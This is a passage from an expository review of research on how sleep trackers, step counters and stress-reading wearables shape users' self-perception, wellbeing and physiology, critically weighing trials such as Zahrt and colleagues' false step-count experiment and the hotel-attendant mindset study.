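Dion, Porteous and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions*, found more positive views in a 2021 Canadian survey. Of 231 people who had used a wearable to monitor their sleep, 44% reported a positive effect on their sleep, 4.5% a negative effect and 48% no effect. The answer options probably raised the share of positive answers, since three were positive ("somewhat positive", "positive" and "very positive") and only one was negative. Someone with a mild complaint may have chosen "no impact".

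Despite this, the users said they slept less than non-users, 5.7 hours a night compared with 6.6. This difference remained after the researchers adjusted for diagnosed sleep disorders, but differences in insomnia symptoms and time taken to fall asleep did not. Poor sleepers may be more likely to buy trackers, and some of those surveyed may have stopped using theirs long before. Dion and colleagues also warn that some users may have copied their answers from their devices. Someone who goes to bed at eleven and gets up at seven might report eight hours of sleep without a tracker, but seven with a watch that subtracts the hour she was awake, even if she slept the same amount both times.

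The same doubt applies to the benefits users report. To say that an app improved her sleep, a person has to compare her sleep with how she would have slept without the app. If she does this by checking whether her scores have gone up, her answer is based partly on the app's own measure of whether it works.

Lower satisfaction among tracker users is also hard to interpret. *Sleep Health, Individual Characteristics, Lifestyle Factors, and Marathon Completion Time*, a study of runners in the 2016 London Marathon, found that those who used trackers were less satisfied with their sleep. The researchers suggest orthosomnia, inaccurate feedback or both as explanations. Runners who were already unhappy with their sleep may also have been more likely to buy trackers.

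The American Academy of Sleep Medicine reports a larger figure, that 76% of Americans lose sleep over worries about sleep. This is almost no evidence about trackers, because the Academy also found that fewer than half of American adults have ever used one. Even if all of those users were among the 76%, more than a quarter of adults would be losing sleep over worries about sleep without ever having tracked it.

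### Trials of real feedback

To find out how trackers affect people, researchers have to decide who sees the data. They have mostly done this with people with insomnia, who tend to think they slept less than instruments record. In *Correcting distorted perception of sleep in insomnia*, Tang and Harvey (2004) had people with insomnia keep a sleep diary for three nights while wearing a research-grade movement sensor. The next day, they showed a randomly chosen half the gap between the two records. Over the next three nights, these people estimated more accurately how long they took to fall asleep, and they were less anxious about sleep than the other half.

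Tang and Harvey (2006), in *Altering misperception of sleep in insomnia*, then tested whether telling people about the gap between their estimated and recorded sleep was enough. Forty-eight people with insomnia recorded their sleep for two nights. Half saw the gap in their own data, while the other half only heard about it. Both groups' estimates became more accurate, but those who saw the gap improved much more in insomnia symptoms, distress and anxiety about sleep, with effect sizes of 0.79 to 1.25, compared with −0.06 to 0.31 for the others. The treatment chapter *Intervention to Reduce Misperception* accordingly warns therapists that talking patients out of their estimates often fails, and has patients learn to download the data from the watch themselves. The 2006 follow-up lasted only two nights, so it doesn't show how long the improvement lasts.

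A larger trial used consumer devices for five weeks. Spina, Andrillon and colleagues (2023), in *Does providing feedback and guidance on sleep perceptions using sleep wearables improve insomnia?*, randomly assigned 113 people with insomnia symptoms to a feedback group or a control group. Everyone received a Fitbit, and most also wore a headband that recorded brain activity. The feedback group could see their Fitbit data every day and received a weekly report that compared their sleep diary with the device data and explained the differences. They also had an hour-long session on how to interpret these differences. The control group wore the same devices with the data hidden and had a shorter session on sleep and healthy sleep habits.

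Afterwards, the feedback group averaged 11.2 on the Insomnia Severity Index, a questionnaire scored out of 28, and the control group averaged 13.3 (d = 0.51). This is good evidence that the programme reduced insomnia symptoms. The effect was smaller than the average of 0.85 that Spina and colleagues cite for cognitive behavioural therapy, the standard psychological treatment. Because the feedback group got the data and the guidance together, the result doesn't show whether wearing a Fitbit alone reduces symptoms. Participants also knew which programme they were in, which could have affected how they described their symptoms.

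At the end of the trial, the two groups slept about equally long. Their Fitbits recorded 6 hours 47 minutes with feedback and 6 hours 50 minutes without, and their diaries showed 6 hours 33 minutes and 6 hours 36 minutes. The gap between diary and device shrank by similar amounts in both groups. So the feedback group rated their insomnia as milder even though they didn't sleep longer than the control group or think they did. They may have become less bothered by the same amount of sleep, which would be closer to a changed standard than to a change in sleep or in beliefs about its length. One participant's comment that "sleep may not be as bad as is recalled" fits this explanation.

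The trial also partly tests the loop that Pham describes. If daily data made people with insomnia try harder to sleep and lie awake as a result, the feedback group should have had higher arousal at bedtime. Its arousal was slightly lower and its anxiety slightly higher, but chance could explain both differences. However, the guidance may have protected people, and the trial excluded anyone who had used a Fitbit in the previous month, so it probably missed people already preoccupied with their scores.

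*A useful tool or a new challenge* (2023) comes closer to ordinary use. For four weeks, 14 patients with insomnia wore a Fitbit and had a self-help booklet, while 12 others only kept a diary. Both groups then reported better sleep and quality of life, with no significant difference between them. The paper concludes that wearables do not necessarily make people with insomnia worry more. That wording is fair, because a comparison of 26 patients would reliably detect only a very large effect (about d = 1.1 or more), and the booklet could have offset some harm from the tracker.

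### Accurate news and good news

The accurate data that seemed to help people with insomnia in these trials were also good news for most participants. At the start of Spina and colleagues' trial, people recorded 39 minutes less sleep a night in their diaries than their Fitbits did. People with insomnia also feel better after made-up good scores than after made-up bad ones, so the benefit in these trials may have come from reassurance rather than accuracy.

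Some of the reassurance may have been false. Spina and colleagues note that Fitbits tend to overestimate sleep in people with insomnia. When they compared the diaries with the headband instead of the Fitbits, the gap was only 21 minutes, although not everyone wore the headband. Tang and Harvey's movement sensors probably had a similar bias. A therapist who shows a patient the gap between diary and device is correcting a real misperception, but may exaggerate its size.

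Errors that make sleep look better than it is can harm people who have a real problem. The 69-year-old patient needed a sleep study, and falsely good data might have kept him from getting one. His tracker couldn't diagnose apnea, but even its rough data were useful because a doctor could act on them, and they led to a test that could make the diagnosis.

Mr. R's tracker gave him a number to reach but no good way to reach it. He took the number as an instruction to try harder, and he had nobody to tell him that eight hours was an arbitrary target or that spending longer in bed might make things worse. Most tracker users also get the data without the hour-long session.

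Accurate data is most likely to hurt people who think they sleep better than they do, and the insomnia trials included few of them. Dion and colleagues cite a 2020 crossover trial in healthy people as evidence that wearables can improve sleep, but there could be an average improvement even if this group were harmed. Researchers could test for this by giving everyone the same tracker, hiding the scores from a random half for several months and offering no guidance. If they collected sleep diaries beforehand, they could then compare people who had underestimated their sleep with those who had overestimated it.

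## Step counts and the sense of being active enough

People can't observe their own sleep, which may be why sleep scores influence them so easily. They are awake when they walk, but few could say whether they took 4,000 or 7,000 steps yesterday, and even fewer know how many they need for good health. Psychologists use the term "activity adequacy mindset" for a person's belief about whether they are active enough to be healthy.

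A tracker gives people a figure to base this belief on. In *Effects of Wearable Fitness Trackers and Activity Adequacy Mindsets*, Zahrt, Evans and colleagues (2023) tested whether a false figure would change the belief, and whether people's health would change with it. They had reason to think the belief might be easy to change, since earlier work had found a correlation of only 0.32 between how active people are and how active they think they are. Their experiment resembled the ones with false sleep scores, but the false feedback lasted four weeks and the researchers also took physical measurements.

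### One watch, four groups

Zahrt and colleagues recruited adults on the West Coast of the United States through flyers and websites such as Craigslist. They chose people who got most of their exercise from walking and had little experience with trackers, so that few would know their usual step count. Each participant wore an Apple Watch for five weeks, supposedly to help develop more accurate fitness tracking. The watch ran an app the researchers had written.

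In the first week, the app recorded steps but didn't display them. For the other four weeks, 41 people saw their accurate count, 40 saw a count 40% too low and 40 saw a count 40% too high. Another 41 saw their accurate count and also received training in how to think about their activity. Someone who walked 7,000 steps would have seen 4,200 in the low-count group and 9,800 in the high-count group. Participants had to complete a short online check-in every day, partly to make sure they knew their count. NextSense's sleep trial ended early because it lacked a check like this.

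The researchers measured the activity adequacy mindset with five questions, including one on how much people thought their current activity benefited their health, and combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7. The table shows how much each group's average changed after the feedback began.

| Measure | Accurate count | Count 40% too low | Count 40% too high | Accurate count and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
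| Activity adequacy mindset (1 to 7) | +0.29 | −0.16 | +0.14 | +0.61 |
| Mental health (1 to 5) | +0.15 | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Self-esteem (1 to 5) | +0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Resting heart rate (beats per minute) | +0.8 | +3.9 | +3.6 | +0.9 |
| Mean arterial pressure (mmHg) | −2.4 | +1.7 | +1.0 | +1.3 |
| Steps per day | +211 | 0 | −275 | +166 |

The low counts reduced the mindset score by 0.40 points, mental health by 0.20 and self-esteem by 0.24 compared with the accurate group, after adjustment for how active people were. They raised mean arterial pressure, the average blood pressure over a heartbeat, by 3.64 mmHg and resting heart rate by 3.54 beats per minute. People in the low-count group also reported eating more high-fat food and less fruit and vegetables. They didn't walk any more than before, although their watches showed them about 2,800 fewer steps a day than they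 had taken.

The accurate count was good news for many participants. According to its registration, *Effects of Physical Activity Adequacy Mindsets on Health and Wellbeing* on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, the trial accepted only people who reported a low level of activity. Yet the participants averaged 7,066 steps a day in the first week, well above the American average of 4,774. Zahrt and colleagues warn that accurate feedback may do less for a typical American. For someone who walks 4,200 steps a day, an accurate count could be as discouraging as the false count was in this trial.

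Zahrt and colleagues expected the high counts to improve the mindset, but the high-count group improved no more than the accurate group. After seeing this result, they suggested that people read 7,000 and 9,800 as much the same, since both fall short of the familiar target of 10,000, while 4,200 seems low. If they are right, the effect of a count depends on which side of a remembered threshold it falls. Critics have called the 10,000-step threshold arbitrary.

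### Heart rate and blood pressure

Most of these outcomes are self-reported. A woman who thinks she has had a lazy month might rate her self-esteem lower because she now judges herself more strictly, or she might remember more of the fatty food she ate. Her answers can't change a blood pressure reading, so if a false step count changes it, something in her body has changed, even if only briefly.

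Zahrt and colleagues propose three ways this could happen. Worry about being inactive could activate the body's stress response, discouragement could lead to a worse diet, or the expectation of poor health could act directly on the body, as in a placebo effect. The researchers took these readings in the laboratory at the start and end of the five weeks. A participant who believed she had barely moved for a month may have been nervous when an experimenter measured her. That would be a real bodily response to the false count, but it wouldn't mean her blood pressure was higher at home.

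The readings in the other groups weaken the case. Blood pressure rose in every group except the accurate one, where it fell by 2.4 mmHg. Chance could explain that fall, which accounts for more than half of the gap between the accurate and low-count groups. If a better mindset lowers blood pressure, it should also have fallen in the training group, whose mindset improved the most, but it rose there too.

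Heart rate didn't follow the mindset either. It rose by nearly as much in the high-count group as in the low-count group, and by less than one beat per minute in the two groups with accurate counts. A false count may unsettle people even when it is flattering, because it doesn't match how much walking they remember. But chance is at least as good an explanation, since each group had about 40 people and participants said afterwards that they had believed their counts.

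### How much of it could be chance

Each result taken alone is weak evidence against chance. A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the feedback had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if P is below 0.05. For the low counts, P was 0.048 for blood pressure, 0.049 for heart rate and 0.03 for both mental health and self-esteem.

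Zahrt and colleagues compared the accurate and low-count groups on 18 outcomes and didn't correct for the number of tests. Seven of the outcomes had P values below 0.05, where chance alone would produce about one. This is the best argument that the low counts had an effect. But the outcomes are related, so the seven results aren't separate pieces of evidence, and all of them depend on the same 41 people in the accurate group. If those people happened to have a good month, the low counts would look harmful in every comparison. None of the seven results would pass a strict correction for 18 tests, which requires a P value below 0.003. The researchers call the study exploratory and the results preliminary.

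The mindset result could also be explained by a difference between the groups that existed before the watches showed anyone a count. The accurate group started with an average score of 3.18 and the low-count group with 3.73, a gap of 0.55. By the later weeks, the averages were 3.47 and 3.57, so even after weeks of seeing counts that were too low, the low-count group rated its activity as slightly more adequate than the accurate group did.

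Some convergence would be likely even without feedback. A group with an unusually high average on one survey probably includes some people who answered more favourably than they normally would, so its average tends to fall on later surveys, a pattern called regression to the mean. If a third of the initial gap was due to this kind of luck, losing that third would account for about 0.18 of the 0.40-point effect. But regression to the mean can't explain the results for mental health and self-esteem, because the low-count group started slightly below the accurate group on both.

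The researchers also left out 45 people, more than a fifth of the participants. Thirty of them didn't complete the study. Eleven strongly suspected that their counts were false, and seven of these had also broken the rules by using another tracking app or comparing steps with friends. The results therefore describe people who trusted the device, as in Semler and Harvey's sleep experiment. Excluding people after random assignment can also make the groups less alike, because participants with accurate counts had no deception to discover.

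No group wore the watch for five weeks without seeing a count, so the improvements in the accurate group may have come from the count, from taking part in a study or from the passage of time. Comparing the accurate and low count groups avoids this problem, because the study was otherwise the same for both.

Nobody appears to have published a replication since 2023. If the true effect on blood pressure is as large as the estimate, a repeat of the same size would have only about an even chance of finding a significant difference. Raising that chance to 80% would take roughly 80 people in each group, twice as many as before. Researchers could also name blood pressure as the main outcome in advance and have people measure it repeatedly at home, so that nervousness at a single laboratory visit would affect the results less.

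### Changing what counts as exercise

In the training, participants watched three short videos about how beliefs about health and activity can become self-fulfilling. They then listed things they had done that week that took some physical effort, including housework, and practised thinking of these as beneficial exercise and congratulating themselves. They repeated a short version of this task in each daily check-in.

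The trained participants' average mindset score rose from 3.48 to 4.06, an improvement 0.57 points larger than in the accurate group. This was the experiment's strongest mindset result (P = 0.002). They also did better than the accurate group on positive feelings and functional health (how well they felt able to manage everyday activities). The two groups did not differ significantly in mental health, self-esteem or heart rate, and the trained participants didn't take more steps.

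Demand characteristics could account for much of the rise in the mindset score, because the videos taught people that seeing their activity as adequate is good for them, and the surveys then asked whether they saw it that way. Even sincere answers don't mean quite the same thing as the answers in the low-count group, who were misinformed about how much they had walked. The training left people with an accurate count but changed which activities they included and how they judged the total, which is closer to a changed standard. An app or an AI exercise coach could teach the same lesson daily and raise its users' ratings without getting them to move more.

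Official guidelines can also change the standard people use to judge their activity. In an experiment that Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, some people read guidelines that called for at least 150 minutes of moderate or 75 minutes of vigorous exercise a week, plus muscle strengthening, and didn't count lighter everyday activity. Others read more lenient guidelines. Those who read the lenient ones judged their own activity to be more adequate and healthier, although nobody had told them anything new about how much they did. A week later, people with a more positive mindset about their activity reported being more active. This finding is weaker, because active people already have good reason to think well of their activity.

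### The hotel attendants

The idea that such a belief could improve health draws heavily on a study of hotel cleaners. In *Mind-Set Matters* (2007), Crum and Langer reported on 84 women who each cleaned about 15 rooms a day. The work easily met the official recommendation of 30 minutes of exercise a day, but two thirds of the women said they didn't exercise regularly. At four hotels, the researchers told the cleaners that their work was good exercise and that, for example, 15 minutes of changing linen burns about 40 calories and 15 minutes of vacuuming burns about 50. Cleaners at the other three hotels heard this only after the study.

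Four weeks later, the informed attendants rated how much exercise they got at 5.7 out of 10, up from 3.8, while the control group's rating stayed at 3.2. The informed group's average weight fell from 145.5 to 143.7 pounds, and its systolic blood pressure (the higher number in a reading) fell from 130 to 120. The control group's average weight fell by 0.2 pounds and its systolic pressure by less than 2 points.

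Crum and Langer attribute the improvement to the change in belief, because hotel managers said the workload had stayed the same and the women reported no change in diet or in exercise outside work. The weight loss makes this hard to accept. At the paper's figure of 3,500 calories per pound of fat, losing 1.8 pounds in four weeks requires a deficit of about 220 calories a day. Unless they mostly lost water, the women must have eaten less, moved more or burned more energy at rest. Crum and Langer acknowledge that the attendants may have eaten better or worked more energetically without reporting it. If so, the message still improved their health, but by changing their behavior.

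Another weakness is that the study assigned whole hotels to each condition. This stopped colleagues from comparing notes, but as Hall points out in *Hotels and houseplants*, something about a particular hotel, such as a change in staff meals, could have affected everyone who worked there. The analysis treated the 84 women as independent, although in some respects the study compared four hotels with three.

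In 2024, the statistician Andrew Gelman and the psychologist Nicholas Brown objected that the informed attendants' own ratings showed an increase in exercise. Aungle, Chen and Holmes replied in *Beyond Statistical Myopia* (2026) that the rating was there to check whether the attendants had believed the message, so the study's researchers wanted it to increase. Brown and Gelman responded in *This is the reason for external replication* (2026) that even if the rating captured only perceived exercise, the study offers no evidence that actual diet and exercise stayed the same. The attendants' own reports and the managers' word do provide some evidence, but it is weak, and nobody gave the attendants pedometers.

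Both sides agree that nobody has repeated the study exactly. Hall cites a failed replication from 2011, which may be the experiment that Zahrt and colleagues say failed to change people's mindsets. If so, it is weak evidence on whether changing their mindsets would have improved their health. *Testing the Effects of an Expectancy-Based Intervention Among Adolescents* (2011) applied the idea to 348 students aged about 14, and concluded that encouraging adolescents to believe they are healthy may not improve their physical health. Healthy teenagers may have had little room to improve, whereas the hotel attendants started with high blood pressure and body fat.

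In the more recent Apple Watch experiment, the training group also learned to see everyday work as exercise, and their mindset improved. After five weeks, they had gained an average of 0.45 pounds (95% confidence interval from a loss of 0.65 to a gain of 1.55), so a loss as large as the hotel attendants' is unlikely. Their blood pressure didn't fall either. Their lives were probably less strenuous than the attendants', and the message may work better for people who do hours of hard physical work. Still, the experiment doesn't support the idea that the belief alone causes weight loss.

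Claims that beliefs affect lifespan rest on observational data. Zahrt and colleagues cite an analysis of three national samples in which people who thought they were less active than others their age had up to a 72% higher risk of death over as long as 21 years, even after the analysts adjusted for actual activity. Brown and Gelman object that the analysts could have chosen from many variables to adjust for, and that different choices could have given different results. People may also know things about their health that a survey or movement sensor misses. A man who gets out of breath on the stairs may call himself less active than his friends because he is already ill, in which case his opinion would predict his death without contributing to it.

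### When counting makes walking feel like work

The studies above concern people's beliefs about how active they are, but merely counting an activity may also change how it feels to do it. Duke University professor Jordan Etkin tested this in six experiments with about 900 people, according to *Why Counting Your Steps Could Make You Unhappier*, an article from the university's Fuqua School of Business. In the first, 105 students spent ten minutes colouring shapes. Those who were told their count coloured more shapes, but did so less creatively and enjoyed it less.

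Etkin then studied 95 students' walking over a day. One group could choose whether to wear a pedometer, and all but four did. They were told to check it regularly. The others wore a pedometer with its display taped shut, supposedly to test its comfort. The students who could see their steps walked farther but enjoyed walking less. In a version with 100 people, Etkin told some to check the display only if they wanted to, and 71% of them said they had checked it regularly anyway. Again, people who could see their count walked more and enjoyed it less. They also said that walking felt more like work, and they were less happy and satisfied at the end of the day.

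Reading experiments helped explain why. Etkin had 310 people read for eight minutes, and some of them could see how many pages they had finished. Seeing the page count made reading less enjoyable, except for people who had been led to think of reading as useful and educational. In another experiment, with 236 people, some had to remember an eight-digit number while they read. They read less but enjoyed it just as much, so distraction probably wasn't why the page count reduced enjoyment. Etkin argues that a count draws attention to output, which makes a pastime feel like a job. People who already think of the activity as work have less enjoyment to lose.

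Two of the experiments also measured what people did next, and those results are harder to dismiss as a change in how people answered questions. People who had seen a page count read less in a further two minutes without one. In an experiment with 66 people, those who could see their progress were less likely to keep reading. They may have lost interest, or they may have been tired of reading because they had already read more pages.

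Etkin found that people who tracked their steps walked more but enjoyed walking less. For a company that makes trackers, this means the proxy, step count, rises while the target, the user's enjoyment, falls, so the device would seem to work. If the user then gave a lower rating, it would reflect a real loss of enjoyment rather than a misjudgment or a higher standard.

Zahrt and colleagues found no increase in walking when people began to see their steps, possibly because the participants already wore the Apple Watch in the first week. People often change their behaviour when they know they are being observed, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. *Hawthorne Effect in Screening Ambulatory Activity Status Using Wearable Pedometers* found that men walked more over seven days when they wore sham step-counting watches. Any such boost in the Apple Watch experiment would have raised the participants'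 starting figure. Etkin's experiments lasted a day at most, and some participants were told to keep checking, so a visible count may also lose its effect over time.

Tracking doesn't seem to reduce enjoyment of every activity. Jin, Halvari and colleagues, in *Self-tracking in effortful activities* (2020), argue that tracking can show a person that she is good at something hard, but reveals little about her ability when the activity is easy. In three experiments with demanding tasks, such as solving riddles, tracking increased enjoyment and feelings of competence more for women than for men. The researchers had expected this because women more often underestimate their abilities. The benefit shrank when they first led women to overestimate themselves. Similarly, in the insomnia trials and the Apple Watch experiment, accurate feedback seemed to help people who had underestimated their sleep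 or activity.

Tracking seems to go along with higher wellbeing on average. In *Self-quantification and consumer well-being* (2025), Jain, Pradhan and colleagues combined 88 studies with 42,102 people and found a positive overall relationship, along with a negative effect through body image and self-esteem. The average may be positive partly because people who feel well are more willing to count their steps. It also combines people who liked their numbers with people who didn't, and in the Apple Watch experiment self-esteem rose slightly in the group with accurate counts and fell in the group with low ones.

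## Stress and emotion readings, and why people defer to them

Anyone can check a step count by counting a hundred steps, but a stress reading is harder to test because a person's own opinion seems to be the best evidence of how stressed she feels. She therefore has good reason to dismiss a reading that contradicts it. Yet in experiments going back to the 1960s, people have often changed their account of what they feel to fit information about their bodies, even when it was false.

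### One signal, two labels

Devices that estimate emotion usually measure arousal, the body's general level of activation. One common measure is skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly. It rises with excitement as well as fear, so the designer has to decide what to call a high reading.

*On Being Told How We Feel* (2018), by Victoria Hollis and colleagues, tested whether word choice matters. The researchers first surveyed 188 people and found strong interest in automatic stress and emotion tracking, which many expected to measure their feelings objectively. Hollis's doctoral dissertation, *On Being ‘Fitter, Happier, and More Productive’* (2018), reports that most respondents who wanted to track calories wanted to reach a goal or improve, while those who wanted to track emotions mainly hoped to understand themselves. One wrote, "Sometimes i cannot tell even my own emotions".

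In the experiment that followed, 64 people received feedback based on their skin conductance. The system presented the same kind of data as a sign of being "alert and engaged" or "stressed", or gave no interpretation. The label had a statistically significant effect on how participants judged their own emotions, but the effect may have been small, and some people may have repeated the label to please the researchers.

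Some participants overrode their own judgment because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked, which is a better reason to defer than politeness. Participants also described how they had tested the system, but they deferred to it anyway. Such tests are easy to pass. For example, if a woman's reading jumps when a door slams, she learns that the sensor responds to arousal, but not whether "stressed" was the right word for how she felt a minute earlier.

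Leaving out the label may not be enough to make people sceptical. *Tensions of Data-Driven Reflection* (Howell, Devendorf and colleagues, 2018) describes a shirt designed to be easy to doubt. Three pinstripes on its sleeve turned from grey to white when the wearer's skin conductance suddenly rose. The researchers kept the detection crude and told the 17 participants that warm sunlight could also change the colour. Over two days, participants linked the changes to a job offer, an angry phone call and Olympic gymnastics. They attributed some changes to cycling or the weather, but rarely questioned whether the shirt reflected their feelings.

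One woman's stripes stayed grey for most of an hour, and she recalled thinking, "Oh my God, I have no feelings." When a stripe finally changed, she exclaimed, "Yes! I have emotions!" But skin conductance doesn't jump when a person is calm or contented, so the grey stripes weren't evidence that she lacked feelings. Although the study was small and had no comparison group, it suggests that people can draw conclusions about themselves from a vague signal even after hearing about its flaws.

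### False heartbeats

Psychologists studied this kind of influence long before wearables existed. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation*, reviewed 25 studies that gave people real or false information about their bodies during an emotional experience. In one of these studies, published in 1966, Valins showed 60 male students pictures of semi-nude women while playing sounds that were supposedly their own heartbeats. The sounds were recordings that sped up, slowed down or stayed steady. The men gave higher ratings of lust when the supposed heartbeat sped up than when it slowed down. Men who were told the same recordings were noise gave lower ratings overall.

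Several later experiments confirmed that a faster heartbeat raised the ratings more than a steady one. It is less clear whether the effect depends on people believing the heartbeat is theirs. In one experiment, the ratings did not differ significantly between men who thought they were hearing their own hearts and men who thought the sounds were irrelevant.

In 2016, Costa and colleagues tested EmotionCheck, a vibrating device that used false feedback to calm people, on students doing a presentation task. Students who believed that a steady vibration of 60 beats per minute was their own heart rate reported less anxiety than those who felt no vibration and those who felt their true heart rate. Another group felt the same slow vibration without explanation. Sun and colleagues list no significant difference between this group and the one that believed the vibration was a heartbeat, so the slow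 rhythm itself may account for some of the calm.

False feedback can also affect the body. In another experiment, 52 people were told to expect a public speaking task, and some felt a vibration 20% slower than their resting heart rate while they prepared. They reported less anxiety than the others and had lower skin conductance. A device that misreports a person's state may therefore shift that state toward the false reading.

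Sun and colleagues rated only four of the 25 studies as good quality. Most participants were students, and nearly all the experiments lasted a single session. The studies are good evidence that false information can influence emotional judgments, but weak evidence about how much a watch influences its owner over a year.

### What a stress score measures

Deferring to a stress score makes sense only if the score is informative. In *Associations Between Ecological Momentary Assessment and Passive Sensor Data*, Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) compared a Garmin watch's stress scores with what students in the Netherlands said they felt. For 85 days, the students wore the watch and answered four short surveys a day, which included rating the statement "I feel stressed right now" from 1 to 7. Every three minutes, the watch calculated a stress score from 0 to 100 using heart rate, heart-rate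 variability and activity.

Among the 730 students in the stress analysis, self-rated stress was almost unrelated to the watch's stress score. When a student's rating was one point higher than usual, the watch's score was on average 0.49 points higher out of 100. Going from the lowest possible rating to the highest would add only about 3 points, whereas going from morning to evening added about 23. The standardised association was 0.026, compared with 0.26 between how well students said they had slept and how long the watch recorded them sleeping. The association also varied between students. If it followed a bell curve, as the researchers' model assumes, about a third of students tended to have lower scores when they felt more stressed.

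The researchers tried 15 ways of matching the scores to the surveys in time, and the result barely changed. *Assessing stress level scores* (2025) also found that Garmin's score was only marginally useful for predicting felt stress. Plain heart rate was more strongly associated with felt stress.

Siepe and colleagues offer several explanations. Excitement can raise the heart rate just as worry does. The body can also be under strain without the person feeling stressed. In an earlier study, Garmin stress scores rose after vaccination even in people who reported no side effects. A single self-report question also can't cover every kind of stress, and most students gave low ratings, which left little variation for the watch to match.

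The score may also be designed partly to please users. About 57% of scores fell between 0 and 25, the range Garmin labels as rest, and an unusual number were exactly 25, the highest value in that range. Siepe and colleagues speculate that Garmin may want to avoid telling people too often that they are stressed.

Universiteit Leiden's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025) told the public that the watch "may often be wrong". Siepe and colleagues' paper is more cautious, because a score can measure felt stress poorly and still measure physical arousal reasonably well. The main mistake may be calling it a stress score. The students may also have seen their scores, though the paper doesn't report how often they looked. If they did look, the tiny association between the scores and their survey answers suggests that they didn't simply copy the scores, so people may defer to them less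 in daily life than in a laboratory.

### Police officers who monitored their stress

Even a poor measure of stress might help people if it prompts them to look after themselves. *The Effects of Self-Monitoring Using a Smartwatch and Smartphone App* (de Vries, Delahaij and colleagues, 2025) tested this with Dutch police officers. The officers spent five weeks without a wearable, then five weeks with a Garmin watch and an app that displayed sleep, steps, stress and energy levels. They filled in questionnaires before, between and after the two periods.

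Among the 79 officers in the analysis, 8 of 15 self-reported outcomes improved more in the period with the watch. The improvements were small, from 0.25 to 0.46 on a scale similar to effect size d. Perceived stress improved most (0.46), followed by the officers' sense that they could regulate their stress (0.41) and general wellbeing (0.40).

The period without the watch always came first, so the watch may not have caused the improvements. A quieter month at work or a change of season could have had the same effect. The officers had also volunteered to try a watch and may have expected it to help. De Vries and colleagues could have separated these explanations by giving half the officers the watch first, or by having half go without it for all ten weeks.

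The study is still mild evidence against the idea that stress scores usually make people feel worse. It may not apply to the most committed tracker users, because the researchers excluded 12 officers who couldn't or wouldn't stop using their own wearables during the first five weeks. Every outcome was self-reported, so we can't tell whether the officers were less stressed or judged their stress differently after weeks of seeing scores for it.

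### Weighing a score against a feeling

Deferring to a device can be reasonable, and a standard statistical formula shows when. Suppose a woman feels that her stress is 7 out of 10, but her watch gives a score equivalent to 4. If both are uncertain estimates of the same thing, the best way to combine them is a weighted average:

estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × feeling

The weight w is the score's share of the total precision, where precision is one divided by variance. Variance is the average squared error, so a source with a variance of 4 is typically off by about 2 points.

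Suppose her feeling has a variance of 4 and she believes the score has a variance of 1. The precisions are 0.25 and 1, so w = 1 / (1 + 0.25) = 0.8. Her estimate is 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 7 = 4.6, much closer to the score than to her feeling. If she is right about the watch, this is sensible, because the combined estimate has a variance of 0.8 and is more reliable than either source alone.

If she makes a mistake, it is to overestimate how precise the watch's score is. The table shows what she should conclude in that case.

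| True variance of the score | Correct weight w | Correct estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 4.6 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 5.5 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 6.9 |

If the score's true variance is 4, it is as reliable as her feeling, and she should settle halfway between them. She gives it a weight of 0.8 instead, so her estimate is 0.9 points too low. Her average squared error is still only 2.72, compared with 4 if she ignored the watch. Giving the score that weight is worse than ignoring it only if the score's true variance is above 6. Siepe and colleagues' results suggest that the variance of Garmin's score, as a measure of felt stress, could be well above that.

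People have several reasons to overrate a device. A watch usually shows a single number with no sign of how far off it might be. Advertising can also encourage trust, and Howell and colleagues quote an advertisement for a Microsoft fitness band that read, "This device can know me better than I know myself". But in *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025), a small study of smartwatch users, people trusted themselves over the data when they were certain how they felt, as the formula predicts. If the woman's feeling had a variance of 0.5 instead of 4, w would fall to 1/3 and her estimate would be 6.

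As with sleep scores, her deference makes the watch look more accurate than it is. If she now reports 4.6, the gap between her rating and the score shrinks from 3 points to 0.6.

All of this assumes that the score and the feeling estimate the same thing. If "stress" means strain on the body, a sensor could detect strain that she doesn't notice. If it means how she feels, her feeling is what the score is supposed to estimate, and she has much less reason to change her answer. She could still be mistaken, for example if she notices how tense she was only after she relaxes. But a precise measure of arousal would not necessarily correct that mistake, and the formula doesn't show how to combine measures of two different things.

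### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats a score as information about a state that stays the same while the person thinks about it. But the score can also direct her attention. In one experiment that Sun and colleagues reviewed, researchers told some men that a recorded heartbeat was irrelevant but asked them to pay attention to it. A faster beat still raised their ratings of the pictures. The formula would give the sound no weight, because it carried no information about the men. In a similar experiment, the effect appeared only in men who believed the heartbeat was their own, so the evidence is mixed.

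Knowing you are being monitored can also change behaviour. One man interviewed for *Data Engagement Reconsidered* (2021), a study of people with stress-tracking watches, said that just knowing the watch was monitoring him helped him control his temper. This effect didn't require him to believe any particular score.

A reading can also make a person anxious. Hollis cites a 2013 experiment by MacLean and colleagues in which people who received stress feedback felt more stressed than those who didn't. Someone who reads that she is stressed may start to worry about it, and her next reading may then be higher because she really is more stressed. In the formula, her stress is a fixed value, whether 7, 4 or something in between, that doesn't depend on what the watch displays.

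Bad news may also influence people more than good news, though the formula gives the same weight to a score 3 points above the woman's feeling as to one 3 points below it. Parrotta, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, tested both directions with 34 people. Before each electric shock, participants listened for a minute to what they believed was their own heartbeat. Compared with an accurate heartbeat, a falsely fast one made the shocks seem more painful (d = 0.46), but a falsely slow one made almost no difference (d = 0.08). Similarly, in the step-count experiment, falsely high counts did not improve people's view of their activity more than accurate counts did.

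Parrotta and colleagues suggest that people readily take a racing heart as a sign of threat, while a slow one may just mean the body is already prepared. In a second experiment, with 29 people, they replaced the heartbeat with an unrelated sound, and the fast and slow versions no longer affected pain differently. That supports their view that the information has to seem to come from the body to have this effect.

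Reassuring feedback helps people feel better in some settings. The slow vibration in the EmotionCheck experiment reduced anxiety, and in another study a slow false heartbeat made people less embarrassed by a video of their own speech. Some users in *The Data-Expectation Gap* felt better after seeing a more positive reading than they expected, but a few felt that their negative emotions had been dismissed.

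### Changing the display

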